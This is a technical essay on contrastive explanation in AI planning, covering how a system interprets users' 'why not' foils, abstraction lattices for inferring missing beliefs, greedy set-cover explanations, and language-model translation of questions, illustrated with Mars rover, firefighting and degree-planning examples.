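A foil with little detail can have the opposite effect. Suppose the Mars operator asks why the rover does not get the sample without going to the base. She is thinking only of the direct route, and her model leaves out the battery charge and the state of the panels. Suppose also that the rover can drive between any two of w0, w1 and the base, and that with working panels one recharge at either waypoint would be enough. The table lists all plans of up to four actions that avoid the base and end with the sample.

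| Actions | Plans that fit her words | Plans that still seem to work once she knows about the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Drive, sample | None |
| 3 | Recharge, drive, sample | This plan |
| 3 | Drive, recharge, sample | This plan |
| 4 | Recharge, recharge, drive, sample | This plan |
| 4 | Recharge, drive, recharge, sample | This plan |
| 4 | Drive, recharge, recharge, sample | This plan |
| 4 | Drive there, drive back, drive there again, sample | None |

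Seven plans fit, and the number is unlimited if plans can be longer. Each action before the sample is either a recharge or a drive to the other waypoint, and the number of drives must be odd for the rover to end up at the rock. This gives 2ⁿ⁻² plans with exactly *n* actions, for a total of 511 plans with up to ten actions.

The charge fluent is enough to refute the direct route, but it refutes only two of the seven plans in the table. The other five include a recharge, so the system must also restore the state of the panels. Her explanation therefore has two fluents instead of one, and the second concerns plans she never considered. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. Their explanation is the smallest the system can identify from the partial plan, and it will refute the plans she had in mind as long as they are among the completions.

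A partial plan can also make the foil impossible to refute. Suppose the system records the operator's idea as "drive from w0 to w1, and later take the sample". The rover could drive to the rock, go to the base, reset, return to the rock and take the sample. This plan contains both actions in the right order and is valid in the planner's model. The system could truthfully reply that her idea takes five actions and the rover's plan takes four, but she would not learn why the direct route fails. The foil would also reveal nothing about her, because it is consistent with the planner's own model.

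How broadly a system should write the foil therefore depends on how the foil will be used. A narrower foil allows a shorter explanation and supports a more specific conclusion about the user's beliefs. However, it is more likely to exclude the plan she had in mind, and with it her actual model, in which case the conclusion may be wrong.

One way to narrow the set of plans is to exclude those in which the user's suggestion serves no purpose. Krarup and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4. Their basic compilation produces a plan in which he sets up the shelf and nobody uses it. A stricter version requires a chain of effects from the suggested action to the goal. In the resulting plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4, picks it up again and continues, and the deliveries take 29 minutes. They add that a user may not want her suggestion to contribute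 to the goal, for example if she only wants to know whether the plan has room for extra work.

### Refuting a whole set at once

A system can't go through 511 plans with the user, but it can point out something they all need. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues use this idea in *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019, published at a conference as *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*) to explain why a task has no solution. In one example, a user wants one taxi for herself and three friends, and the booking service says that they need two. Any one-taxi plan would at some point put three passengers in the taxi, but a new city rule allows only two.

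Sreedharan and colleagues treat a partial foil, which they call *plan advice*, as a set of extra constraints on the task. The advice can make a solvable task unsolvable, as when the operator wants to avoid the base. It can also outline a solution to a task that was already unsolvable.

As in the rover example, the system has only a set of abstractions of the planner's model, one of which is the user's model. Restoring a fluent to an abstract model can rule out plans but cannot make new ones valid. So if restoring a set of fluents refutes the foil in the most abstract candidates where the foil works, restoring them also refutes it in every more detailed version of those candidates. The system can therefore refute the foil without identifying the user's model.

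Applied to the operator's question, the method has three steps:

1. Find fluents that leave no plan that avoids the base. These are the charge and the state of the panels.
2. Go back to a slightly more abstract model in which some plan still works, and find its *landmarks*, the conditions that every valid plan must make true at some point. If the model includes the charge but not the panels, one landmark is a charge above 75%.
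3. Return to the detailed model and find the first landmark that the rover can no longer reach. With the panels off and the base excluded, this is the charge.

The system can now show the operator that the rover needs more charge to take the sample and that, with its panels off, it can recharge only at the base. This explanation covers every plan that fits her words, however long the plan is. It is easier to follow, but it still includes the fact about the panels, so she has just as many facts to take in.

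### Translating free questions with language models

All these methods start from a formal foil, and most users will not write one. Valmeekam and colleagues' system accepts speech but expects full action names in a fixed sentence pattern. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) let users ask freely and have a large language model translate the question.

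The test task is planning a family's afternoon when there isn't time for every activity. The user chooses which goals the plan must meet, such as a violin lesson for Alice, and can ask about the others. A foil here is a goal that the plan doesn't meet, rather than a list of actions. A language model, the *question translator*, identifies the type of question and the goals it is about. It would translate "Do I have the time to buy shoes?" as a question about whether the plan can satisfy the shopping goal. For a goal not yet on the list, a *goal translator* writes a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. "Never bring kids shopping" becomes a formula that forbids the children from being at the shop at any step. A conventional algorithm then works out which goals conflict, and a language model puts the result into words.

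Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from a study in which 66 people used this interface. The question translator identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. In most of the failures, it asked for unnecessary clarification or treated a new question as a follow-up to an earlier answer. Users then usually had to ask again. These errors are fairly safe for a system meant to learn about the user, because the system doesn't record a wrong foil.

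The accuracy could be lower for foils that people write entirely in their own words. Participants took 62% of their questions from system-written suggestions, so a random sample would probably include many of these. The translator also only had to match each question to a fixed list of 19 goals. Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the goal translator so that everyone worked on the same task, so the study did not test the component that writes new constraints. But they used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

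Some translation errors hardly affect the answer but can still distort what the system infers about the user. The system runs the same computation for "Why is the violin lesson not in the plan?" and "Can the violin lesson be in the plan?", so if the translator confuses them, the user still gets roughly the information she wanted. But a user who asks whether the lesson can fit has not said that she expected it, so her question provides no foil from which to infer her beliefs.

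An error in the content of the foil is more serious. Suppose the engineer's only mistake is thinking that the panels are on, and he types, "Why not charge up at the rock before sampling?" The table shows what a system would conclude from three versions of his foil.

| Recorded foil | Conclusion about the engineer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the rock, recharge there, take the sample | He does not know that the panels are off | Yes |
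| Drive to the rock, take the sample | He does not know about the charge requirement | No |
| Raise the charge in any way before sampling | He has no mistaken belief, because the rover's plan already does this | No |

In the second row, the translator has dropped the recharge, so the system rules out every candidate model that contains the charge requirement, including the engineer's real one. Later questions cannot restore that model unless the system accounts for the chance that it misread an earlier question. A system that only restricts the planner's model would also give him an unhelpful answer, but it would store nothing false about him, and he could rephrase the question.

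Fouilhé and colleagues include a check that can catch such errors. Their system translates the formal question back into plain language and shows it to the user, so the engineer could notice that the recharge was missing.

However, he might overlook a detail that the translator added. In one of their examples, from a delivery task, a user asks the system to deliver package p2 before p0. The system replies that it understood this as not delivering p0 to Lopez until p2 has reached Jones. The user had named neither recipient, and the language model took both from the planning task. If she had wrongly believed that p2 was going to Smith, this translation would have replaced her belief with the planner's, and the recorded foil would not show her mistake.

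## Checking whether the question shows a mistaken belief

A foil that the system has recorded correctly may turn out to be a good plan. The planner may have chosen between two equally good options, or missed a better one. Before a system looks for the user's mistake, it should therefore run the foil in the planner's own model. There are three possible results:

- *Invalid.* No plan that fits the foil reaches the goal. The rover's direct route is invalid because the charge is too low.
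- *Valid but costlier.* Some plan fits the foil, but the planner's own plan is cheaper. Visiting the rock before the base, for example, takes five actions instead of four.
- *Valid and at least as good.* If a second charging station stood next to the lander, a plan that used it would cost no more than the rover's plan.

In the last case, the question does not reveal any error by the user. She may be wrong about other things, but her foil is not evidence of that.

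### When the alternative is just as good

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains the results of optimisation problems and includes this check.

 One of their examples is a program that assigns university subjects to six semesters, so that the skills a student acquires match her desired job as closely as possible. When she asks about an alternative, the system looks for a plan that meets three requirements:

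- it follows the rules of the degree;
- it includes the alternative she asked about;
- it matches the job at least as well as the recommended plan.

If such a plan exists, her alternative is as good as the recommendation. If not, a solver returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, meaning that removing any one of them would end the conflict. If this set includes the third requirement, Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that the alternative is possible but worse. If it contains only the alternative and rules of the degree, the alternative is impossible.

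In the paper's example, the recommended plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it is not in semester 4. Operating Systems Programming, a compulsory subject, runs only in autumn (semesters 1, 3 and 5). Students must first take one of two other subjects, which run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. If she took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, she could not take either of these until semester 6, which is too late for Operating Systems Programming. But she could take Programming Fundamentals in semester 3, one of the two spring subjects in semester 4 and Operating Systems Programming in semester 5, and the plan would match her job equally well.

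Lera-Leri and colleagues also asked a large language model why the subject was not in semester 3, giving it the recommended plan and the data but not the result of the check. The model wrongly answered that placing it there would violate the prerequisites of later subjects. They attribute this error to language models' tendency to accept what a question implies, here that something is wrong with semester 3. A system that relied on this answer would conclude that the student did not know a prerequisite rule, even though her suggestion broke none.

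This single example doesn't show how often such errors happen. When the researchers evaluated the quality of explanations, they left out questions whose alternative was as good as the recommendation. They generated the explanations with GPT-4o, which they chose in March 2025, and newer models may do better. The check is fast, taking the solver about a hundredth of a second for most of the degree-planning questions.

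The minimal set of conflicts can still mislead a system about *why* an alternative fails. Suppose a student asks for a subject that the university no longer offers and that would also worsen the match with her job. Either problem alone rules out her alternative, so the solver could return a set that includes only the worse match. Her request would then look possible but worse, when it is impossible. To avoid this, the system can run the check again without the third requirement.

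### How far to trust the check

A planner can show that a foil is at least as good as its own plan by finding one plan that fits the foil and costs no more. The other two results are harder to establish because the planner has to show that no such plan exists.

| Result | What the planner has to show | What the foil may mean |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good | One plan that fits the foil and costs no more than its own | The user has made no visible error |
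| Valid but costlier | One valid plan that fits the foil, and proof that none is as cheap as its own | She is wrong about the costs, overlooked the cheaper plan, or wants something that the costs leave out |
| Invalid | Proof that no valid plan fits the foil | She is wrong about the facts, or overlooked a consequence |

In experiments for *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about plans for 12 problems and had a planner search for a plan that fitted each foil. In 86 cases, it found none within the time limit, which left open whether one existed.

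On the harder problems, many of the random foils led to better plans than the original. In a problem about moving and stacking crates, replacing one action cut the plan's duration from 256 to 171 time units. If a random suggestion can improve a plan this much, a system should not assume that a user who disagrees with the planner is wrong.

### Five reasons to suggest a plan that fails

Even an invalid foil need not come from a mistaken belief. Suppose an operator asks why the rover does not drive straight to the rock. There are at least five possible reasons:

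- *A false or missing belief.* She does not know that sampling requires a charge above 75%.
- *An unstated preference.* She wants a photograph of the rock in the morning light, and the direct route gets the rover there soonest.
- *Limited ability to work out consequences.* She knows the requirement and the current charge, but has not put them together.
- *Curiosity.* She wants to see what would happen.
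- *An objection.* She thinks that the planner's model is wrong, because she has seen the rover take samples with less charge.

Krarup and colleagues mention users whose preferences the model leaves out, users who do not want to reason through the details, and users who are just exploring. A sceptical expert may also use a question to expose a weakness in the plan. In that case, the foil may be better evidence of an error in the planner's model than of one in the user's.

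They also describe a project to automate drilling in which users' questions changed over time. At first, users mainly asked about the model as a whole, to check that they understood it and that it was correct. Once they knew the model well and trusted it, they asked more often about particular actions and their alternatives. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that "why not" questions may become more common as users learn the model. If so, a system that treats every such question as a sign of ignorance would do worst with its most experienced users.

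### Different models or different capabilities

Krarup and colleagues use a formal definition to separate what a person believes from how well she plans. An agent's *planning capability* is a partial function from planning models to plans. Given a model, it returns the plan that the agent would come up with, or nothing if the agent can't find one. If *K*ᴴ is the user's capability and *K*ᴿ is the planner's, they disagree when

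*K*ᴴ(*M*ᴴ) ≠ *K*ᴿ(*M*ᴿ).

The user and the planner can disagree even if their models are identical, because their capabilities can differ. The user's capability depends on her understanding, patience and effort. Krarup and colleagues do not assume that her reasoning is sound, so her plan may fail even in her own model. The planner's capability depends on its search method and the time and memory available.

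A user can also expect the planner's plan even though their models differ. An operator who wrongly thinks that the rover has to reset at the lander every morning would expect the detour, so she would not ask about it. The system would then not detect that she doesn't know about the battery requirement.

If the user expected the foil, it reveals *K*ᴴ(*M*ᴴ), the result of her beliefs and her reasoning together. To recover her beliefs, the system has to assume something about her reasoning. The original work on model reconciliation assumed that the user plans as well as the planner does, so any disagreement would come mainly from differences between their models.

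How much this assumption matters depends on the user. Suppose that everyone who does not know about the charge requirement asks about the direct route, and that 10% of those who do know about it overlook it and ask too. If 30% of new operators do not know about the requirement, the chance that a new operator who asks is one of them is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or 81%. If only 5% of experienced operators do not know about it, the chance for them is 34%, so an experienced operator who asks has more likely overlooked the requirement.

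A valid foil that has a higher cost than the planner's plan is weaker evidence of a false belief than an invalid foil. To infer a false belief from an invalid foil, the system has to assume that the user can tell whether a plan works, but with a higher-cost foil it has to assume that she can find the lowest-cost plan, which is much harder. She may have the same model as the planner but have settled for the first plan that seemed good enough.

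### One foil as evidence of beliefs and preferences

In the firefighting example from Valmeekam and colleagues, the fire chief wants to send out small engines, send out big engines, address the media and post on social media. Of these four actions, the system's suggested plan includes only sending out small engines and addressing the media. The system can use her foil in two ways.

The foil first provides evidence about her beliefs. In the planner's model, sending out the small engines rules out sending the big ones, and the post rules out the media address. If all four actions work together in her model, that model must lack both effects, unless she thinks another action can undo them.

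Correcting either mistake is enough to refute the foil, so the system explains only how the post affects the media address. She may still believe that both kinds of engine can go out together. Valmeekam and colleagues' system already has her model, so it can track the remaining error. A system that has to infer her model should record both missing effects and not assume that refuting the foil has corrected both mistakes.

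Valmeekam and colleagues also treat the foil as evidence of the user's unstated preferences. In this case, they suggest that she may want the big engines and the social media post. After the foil fails, their system offers three ways to find a plan closer to what she wants.

The *closest-plan* procedure keeps as much of the foil as possible. It uses the checklist compilation, but also lets the planner tick off one of the user's actions with a dummy action that does nothing else and has a much higher cost than the real one. The lowest-cost plan therefore omits as few of the user's actions as possible.

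In the example, this procedure keeps the small engines and the media address, which were already in the suggested plan. It drops the two actions that Valmeekam and colleagues identify as the user's possible preferences. Any plan with one kind of engine and one way of reaching the media would keep just as many of her actions. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may drop the actions that matter most to her, so she can edit the result and try again.

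The *conflict-set* procedure searches the subsets of the foil, starting with the smallest, for actions that cannot appear in the same plan. It finds two conflicts, one between the small and big engines and one between the post and the media address. The chief then chooses one action to drop from each pair. Valmeekam and colleagues note that a user may need further explanation before she can resolve a conflict. The chief would probably need it for the engines if she had learned only about the media.

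The *plausible-set* procedure works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole foil, removes actions until a plan exists, and shows the user the largest subsets that work. This example has four such subsets, each with one kind of engine and one way of reaching the media. If she picks the subset with the big engines and the media address, the system returns a plan that contains both.

For this foil, the conflict-set procedure took 30 seconds and the plausible-set procedure took 29. Both may become slow for longer foils, because the number of subsets doubles with each added action, from 16 for four actions to more than a million for 20. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test any of the three procedures with users.

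The chief's choice between feasible plans is better evidence of her preferences than the original foil. When she wrote the foil, she thought she could have all four actions, so she had no reason to rank them. But her choice may still depend on a false belief, for example if she picks the big engines because she wrongly thinks they will arrive sooner.

### Users who know the rules but not the trade-offs

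A user may know all the rules and still ask for a combination of goals that no plan can achieve. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) propose a way to answer such questions in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*. If the user asks why the plan does not achieve certain goals, the system tells her which other goals she would have to give up to achieve them.

These answers use *plan-property dependencies*. A plan property is anything that is either true or false of a plan, such as delivering a package or using the same truck for two packages. A set of properties *A* excludes a set *B* when no plan satisfies every property in both. The system can therefore work out every answer from the smallest sets of properties that no plan can satisfy together.

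Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, give an example with five packages and two trucks. Each truck has three units of fuel and uses one on every stretch of road. The user can ask for 11 properties, which makes 2,048 possible combinations, and there are ten minimal conflicts among them. Suppose she wants the red truck to avoid the road between the café and the packing station. Three of the conflicts involve this property. To avoid the road, she would have to give up:

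- delivering package 4 to the post office;
- using the same truck for packages 0 and 2;
- either delivering package 3 to the orange house or using the same truck for packages 2 and 3.

The system reports only the conflicts that affect what the current plan achieves. The user learns the result of a search that would be hard to do in her head, but nothing new about the roads or the fuel.

Eifler and Hoffmann tried this with six planning researchers, who had time to study the task beforehand. Each property was worth one to three points, and the participants had up to ten attempts to find a plan with a high total. Almost all of them began by selecting goals that no plan could achieve together. This suggests that even experts who know the rules may ask for a plan that cannot exist, although some may just have been trying things out.

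The three researchers who could ask questions all reached 9 points, after 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three who could not, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that the explanations helped. The points also gave everyone the same clear preferences, but the method is meant for users whose preferences are hard to put into numbers.

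The system can calculate all the dependencies in advance or only those that a question requires. In tests on standard planning problems, Eifler and colleagues found the first option reasonably feasible and the second considerably more effective.

Explaining a trade-off may not satisfy a user who is wrong about the rules. If she thinks the trucks can refuel, she will not see why avoiding one road should affect the deliveries. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that an explanation can rest on assumptions that the user then questions. If she replies, "Can't the truck just refuel?", she reveals a false belief that was not apparent from her first question.

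### Telling the reasons apart

What the user does after learning why her foil fails can help to show why she suggested it.

| Reason for the foil | Likely response |
|---|---|
| False or missing belief | She drops the foil and takes the new fact into account in later suggestions |
| Unstated preference | She asks for the nearest feasible plan, or accepts a higher cost to keep part of the foil |
| Limited ability to work out consequences | She drops the foil, but already knew the fact |
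| Curiosity | She moves on to another alternative, whatever the answer |
| Objection | She keeps the foil and disputes the fact or the cost |

No single response shows whether the user held a mistaken belief. She may drop the foil because she has learned something, has noticed her own oversight, or was only curious. To distinguish the first two, the system could tell her which step fails before explaining why. An operator who had overlooked the charge requirement might then mention the battery herself, which she could not do if she had never heard of the requirement.

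Accepting a higher cost is also ambiguous. When a foil is valid but has a higher cost than the planner's plan, Valmeekam and colleagues' system reports the difference and lets the user insist on the foil, since she may have a preference that the model leaves out. But she might also insist because she thinks the planner has overestimated the foil's cost.

The end of the conversation may be even less informative, because a user who stops asking questions may be convinced or may have given up. In Krarup and colleagues' system, the user may accept the latest plan, return to the original, settle on one in between, or reject them all, and the system cannot determine which.

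None of these researchers tested whether the responses in the table identify the reason for a foil. Valmeekam and colleagues withheld two facts from every student in their user study, so they could not compare students who lacked a fact with students who had some other reason to ask. Krarup and colleagues had 20 people use their system but did not track how the users' beliefs changed or why the users stopped. Lera-Leri and colleagues generated their questions automatically. Researchers could test this directly by withholding a rule from some participants, giving others a preference and putting others under time pressure, then comparing how the groups respond when their foils fail.

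## Recovering a user's model that lacks some of the planner's details

If a foil fails because the user is missing a fact, the system still has to work out which fact to tell her. *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) proposed a way to do this without a copy of her model. The method, hierarchical expertise-level modelling (HELM), assumes that the user sees the task as the planner does, but in less detail. Sreedharan and colleagues revised and extended it in the 2021 paper that contrasts the operator's question about the rover with the engineer's.

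### Deleting fluents from the planner's model

An *abstraction* is a simplified version of the planner's model. The system makes one by deleting chosen fluents from the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action.

In the 2021 example, sampling the rock has four preconditions: the rover is at w1, it has a storage compartment, the compartment is empty, and the charge is above 75%. Sampling makes "the rover has a rock sample" and "the compartment is full" true, and makes "the compartment is empty" and "the charge is above 75%" false. If the system deletes the fluents for the charge and the full compartment, the action keeps three preconditions and two effects: the rover has a rock sample, and the compartment is no longer empty. Someone with this model would think the rover can sample whenever it is at the rock with an empty compartment.

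Every plan that is valid in the detailed model is also valid in the abstraction. Suppose the same plan runs in both models. The initial states agree on all the fluents that the abstraction keeps, and each action changes those fluents in the same way in both models, so the states continue to agree. If the plan leads to state *s* in the detailed model, it leads to *s* \ Λ in the abstraction, which is *s* without the set Λ of deleted fluents. The abstraction may drop some action preconditions or goal conditions, but it never adds any, so every action in the plan can still run and the plan still reaches the goal.

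A plan that works in an abstraction can fail once a fluent is restored, as the direct route to the rock does when the charge fluent is added back. A plan that already fails in the abstraction will still fail after the fluent is restored.

As Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book, the planner's plan is valid in every abstraction, so the system doesn't have to convince the user that it works and can concentrate on the foil. Once the system has refuted a foil, restoring more fluents later can't make it valid again. The short explanation of why the Fetch robot tucks in its arm lacked this guarantee, because another fact about the robot could make the plan look invalid again.

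The argument depends on what happens when an action's preconditions do not hold. In the 2018 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues, such an action has no effect and the plan continues. Their example foil includes a step of this kind, in which the rover is told to drive from the lander to w1 when it is already at w1. Under this rule, deleting a fluent can make a working plan fail. Suppose the rover tries to collect soil with too little charge, then resets at the lander and returns for the rock. In the detailed model, the attempt does nothing, so the compartment is still empty when the rover samples the rock. Without the charge fluent, the attempt fills the compartment, and the rover has no room for the rock.

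The 2018 example deals with this by making an action's effects uncertain whenever the system deletes one of its preconditions. The 2021 version counts a plan as invalid if any of its actions cannot run, which is the usual definition in planning, so the system can simply delete the fluent.

### A lattice of eight models

The system's designer chooses which fluents a user might not know about. Deleting different combinations of these fluents from the planner's model gives a set of candidate user models, which form the *model lattice*. The planner's model is at the bottom, the most abstract models are at the top, and each link joins two models that differ by one fluent. In a *complete* lattice, every combination has its own model, so *n* fluents give 2ⁿ models.

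Sreedharan and colleagues use five fluents for the rover, including three battery thresholds. Three fluents are enough to show how the method works:

- the charge is above 75%;
- the storage compartment is full;
- the solar panels are active.

All three are false at the start. Sampling requires the charge fluent to be true. Recharging from the solar cells makes it true but requires active panels. The table shows whether two foils are valid in each of the eight models. The operator's foil is to drive to the rock and sample it, and the engineer's is to drive there, recharge and then sample.

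| Fluents in the model | Operator's foil | Engineer's foil |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Valid | Valid |
| Compartment | Valid | Valid |
| Panels | Valid | Invalid |
| Compartment and panels | Valid | Invalid |
| Charge | Invalid | Valid |
| Charge and compartment | Invalid | Valid |
| Charge and panels | Invalid | Invalid |
| All three (planner's model) | Invalid | Invalid |

The *consistent models* for the operator are the four without the charge fluent. For the engineer, they are the four without the panels fluent. Two of the engineer's models also lack the charge fluent, so recharging is a useless but harmless step in those two.

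Whether a fluent makes a plan fail doesn't depend on the other fluents in the model, because its value at each step depends only on its initial value and the actions that change it. A foil is therefore valid in exactly the models that leave out every fluent on which it fails. If it fails on *b* of the *n* fluents in a complete lattice, 2ⁿ⁻ᵇ models are consistent with it.

A foil with more faults narrows the set of possible user models further. Suppose another operator suggests driving to the rock, emptying the compartment and then sampling. In the 2018 version of the rover, the compartment must be full before it can be emptied, so this plan fails on both the compartment and the charge. Only two models remain, one with none of the three fluents and one with only the panels.

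Each model in the lattice contains either everything the planner's model contains about a fluent or nothing about it. An operator might know that sampling requires a charge above 75% but not that a reset at the lander restores the charge, and no model in the lattice represents this partial knowledge.

Sometimes no model is consistent with a foil. If a user suggests sampling the rock from w0, her plan fails in all eight models because none of them leaves out the rover's position. The system can then infer that either her model is not in the lattice or her plan fails even in her own model. A designer could ensure that some model is always consistent with the foil by letting the system delete every fluent, but then no foil could show that the lattice was wrong. As Sreedharan and colleagues note, the most abstract model would be empty, which amounts to a user who thinks every plan is feasible.

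### Finding the fluents that refute a foil

An *explanatory set* is a set of fluents that refutes all of a user's foils. The charge fluent forms such a set for the operator, and the panels fluent does for the engineer. If the foils are invalid, at least one explanatory set exists, because restoring every missing fluent gives the planner's own model.

The system does not know which consistent model is the user's, but it only has to test the most abstract ones, which Sreedharan and colleagues call the *minimal abstracting set*. It looks for fluents that refute the foils in these models. The same fluents also refute the foils in the user's model, because extra detail can't make a failing plan work.

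The models in the minimal abstracting set are always at the top of the whole lattice, so the system only has to test the top models. This saves a lot of work, since a complete lattice over 20 fluents has more than a million models. The lattice in the 2021 paper is not complete and has more than one model at the top. Seven of its models are consistent with the operator's foil, and two of those make up that set.

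To choose the fluents, the system finds each one's *resolution set*, the foils that fail once it restores that fluent. Restoring two fluents refutes exactly the foils in either resolution set, so a single fluent is always enough to refute a foil that is one complete plan.

Refuting a partial foil can require more details. The system needed both the charge and the panels to refute every plan that avoids the base, because neither detail's resolution set contains all of those plans.

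If several fluents would work, the system chooses the explanation that makes the fewest changes to the user's model, the measure Sreedharan and colleagues use. Restoring a fluent means telling her its initial value and how every action depends on it or changes it. For the charge, this includes telling her that soil sampling also needs more than 75%, even though she asked only about a rock. A fluent that appears in many actions therefore takes many changes to explain.

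Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be much longer than an explanation from ordinary model reconciliation, because the user may already know many of these details. Someone who knows everything about the battery except today's charge needs only one correction, but the method still gives her the whole list.

If the user's model is in the lattice, not knowing which one it is does not make the explanation any longer. A fluent that refutes one of her foils cannot already be in her model, because the foil would have failed there. Every model she could have therefore lacks all the fluents that could refute her foils, so the shortest explanation is the same for each. Earlier work on uncertain user models lacked this guarantee, and an explanation that worked for every possible model could contain facts that the actual user did not need.

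The procedure resembles counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique for checking that software or hardware meets its specification. A checker starts with a coarse model of a program and looks for a run in which something goes wrong. If that run could not happen in the real program, the checker adds just enough detail to exclude it. A foil is similar to such a run because it works in a simplified model but not in the detailed one. However, unlike the checker's coarse model, the model that produced the foil is unknown to the planner.

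### Refuting several foils at the lowest cost

Choosing fluents for several foils is a version of the *set cover* problem. In its weighted form, each set has a weight, and the task is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that covers every element. Here the elements are the foils, the sets are the resolution sets, and the weight is the effort of explaining each fluent.

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some set of *m* fluents refutes all the foils is NP-complete. Checking a proposed set is quick, because the system only has to restore the fluents and run each foil. They show that finding such a set can be hard by turning any set cover problem into an explanation problem with one foil for each element and one fluent for each set.

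In such a planning task, each foil can be a single action that reaches the goal. The action for an element requires the fluents of all the sets that contain it, and those fluents are false at the start. Restoring a fluent then refutes exactly the foils for the elements in its set. An algorithm that always found the smallest explanation quickly would also solve set cover quickly, which no known algorithm does for every case.

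To find the cheapest explanation, the system can search through combinations of fluents. A faster option is a greedy algorithm:

1. Find the minimal abstracting set and the resolution set of each fluent.
2. For each fluent, divide its cost by the number of remaining foils that it would refute.
3. Add the fluent with the lowest result to the explanation, and cross off the foils that it refutes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no foils remain.

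The greedy choice can miss the lowest-cost explanation. Suppose an operator suggests three plans that all end with sampling the rock and never visit the lander. In the first, the rover photographs the rock with an uncalibrated camera before sampling it. In the second, it takes a shortcut over a ridge it cannot cross. In the third, it sends data to the lander from w1, which is out of radio range. All three also fail because the charge is too low. The table gives an illustrative cost for each fluent.

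| Fluent | Changes to her model | Foils it refutes |
|---|---|---|
| The camera is calibrated | 2 | Photograph |
| The rover can cross the ridge | 3 | Short cut |
| The lander is in radio range of w1 | 6 | Sending data |
| The charge is above 75% | 7 | All three |

The algorithm first picks the camera, which costs 2 and refutes one foil, over the charge, which costs 7 and refutes three, or about 2.3 per foil. With two foils left, the charge would cost 3.5 per foil, so the algorithm picks the ridge at 3. For the last foil, it picks the radio range at 6 over the charge at 7. The explanation costs 11 in total, although the charge alone would have refuted all three foils for 7.

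The 2018 and 2021 papers both state that the greedy explanation costs at most ln *k* times as much as the cheapest one, where *k* is the largest number of foils that any one fluent refutes. This cannot be right as printed, because if every fluent refutes only one foil, *k* is 1 and ln *k* is 0, so the explanation would have to cost nothing. In the example, *k* is 3 and ln 3 is about 1.1, which would limit the greedy explanation's cost to 7.7.

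The correct factor is the harmonic number

*H*(*k*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*,

which is roughly ln *k* + 0.58 for large *k*. *New Greedy Heuristics For Set Cover and Set Packing* (2013) attributes this result to Chvátal and uses price patterns like the one in the table to show how close the greedy algorithm can come to the limit. *Verified Approximation Algorithms* (2021) gives a computer-checked proof. With *k* = 3, the factor is about 1.83 and the limit is 12.8, which the greedy explanation respects. With *k* = 1, the factor is 1, so the greedy explanation is the cheapest one. The slip affects only the guarantee, not the algorithm, and in the researchers' own tests the greedy explanations cost only slightly more than the cheapest ones.

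### Foils that work but cost more

Sreedharan and colleagues extend the method to foils that are valid but cost more than the planner's plan. They also let an action's cost depend on the situation. Lifting a heavy block, for example, may cost more than lifting a light one. The system shows the user the cost of its plan, and she names alternatives she thinks would cost less.

If an abstraction leaves out how heavy a block is, it uses the lowest cost that lifting the block could have. Restoring a fluent can therefore raise the apparent cost of a foil but never reduce it. Once the foil appears to cost more than the planner's plan, learning about more fluents won't change that, so the system can again work from the minimal abstracting set.

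The greedy algorithm no longer applies, however, because two fluents may together refute a foil that neither refutes alone. Suppose the planner's plan costs 10, a foil appears to cost 7, and restoring each of two fluents adds 2 to the foil's cost. Restoring one brings the foil to 9, still below the plan's cost, but restoring both brings it to 11. The system then has to search through combinations of fluents.

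### Why every foil leads to the same starting model

Sreedharan and colleagues describe the method as estimating the user's level of expertise from her foils. One might therefore expect the operator and the engineer to have different minimal abstracting sets. In a complete lattice they have the same one, and so does every other user. The researchers do not state this consequence, but it follows from their definitions:

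1. The method assumes that the user's model is in the lattice and that her foils are valid in it.
2. A complete lattice has a single most abstract model, which leaves out all the fluents that the user might not know about. This model is an abstraction of every other model in the lattice, including hers.
3. A plan that is valid in a model is also valid in its abstractions, so all of her foils are valid in the most abstract model.
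4. The most abstract model is therefore consistent with her foils. No other model is as abstract, so it is the only member of the minimal abstracting set.

In the eight-model lattice, the system starts from the model with none of the three fluents, no matter who is asking. The operator and the engineer still get different answers, but only because their plans fail on different fluents. A new operator who has heard about the solar cells, but not about the charge requirement, might also suggest recharging at the rock, and she would then get the engineer's answer.

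The method can thus refute a foil without locating the user in the lattice, which is an advantage when the only aim is to answer her. Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book that it can also help a user who knows all the facts but has overlooked a consequence, since she can recheck her plan in a simpler model that contains only the relevant details.

In a later paper, Sreedharan and colleagues describe their earlier method as searching for the level of abstraction at which the user's foil would work. In a complete lattice, the most abstract level always passes that test, which limits what the method can infer about her beliefs. The other levels consistent with her foils distinguish her from other users, but the consistent set shows only which fluents she must be missing. However many foils she names before receiving an explanation, she might still know none of the details.

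### Building knowledge about users into the lattice

The system can learn more from a foil if the designer leaves some models out of the lattice. Suppose every user has had training on the battery, the solar panels or both. The designer can then remove the two models that contain neither fluent, which leaves two models at the top of the lattice, one with only the charge fluent and one with only the panels fluent. Of these two, the direct route is consistent only with the panels model, and the engineer's foil only with the charge model. The system can now infer that the operator had the panel training and the engineer the battery training. These conclusions depend on the designer's assumption that every user has had at least one kind of training, and they may be wrong if that assumption is.

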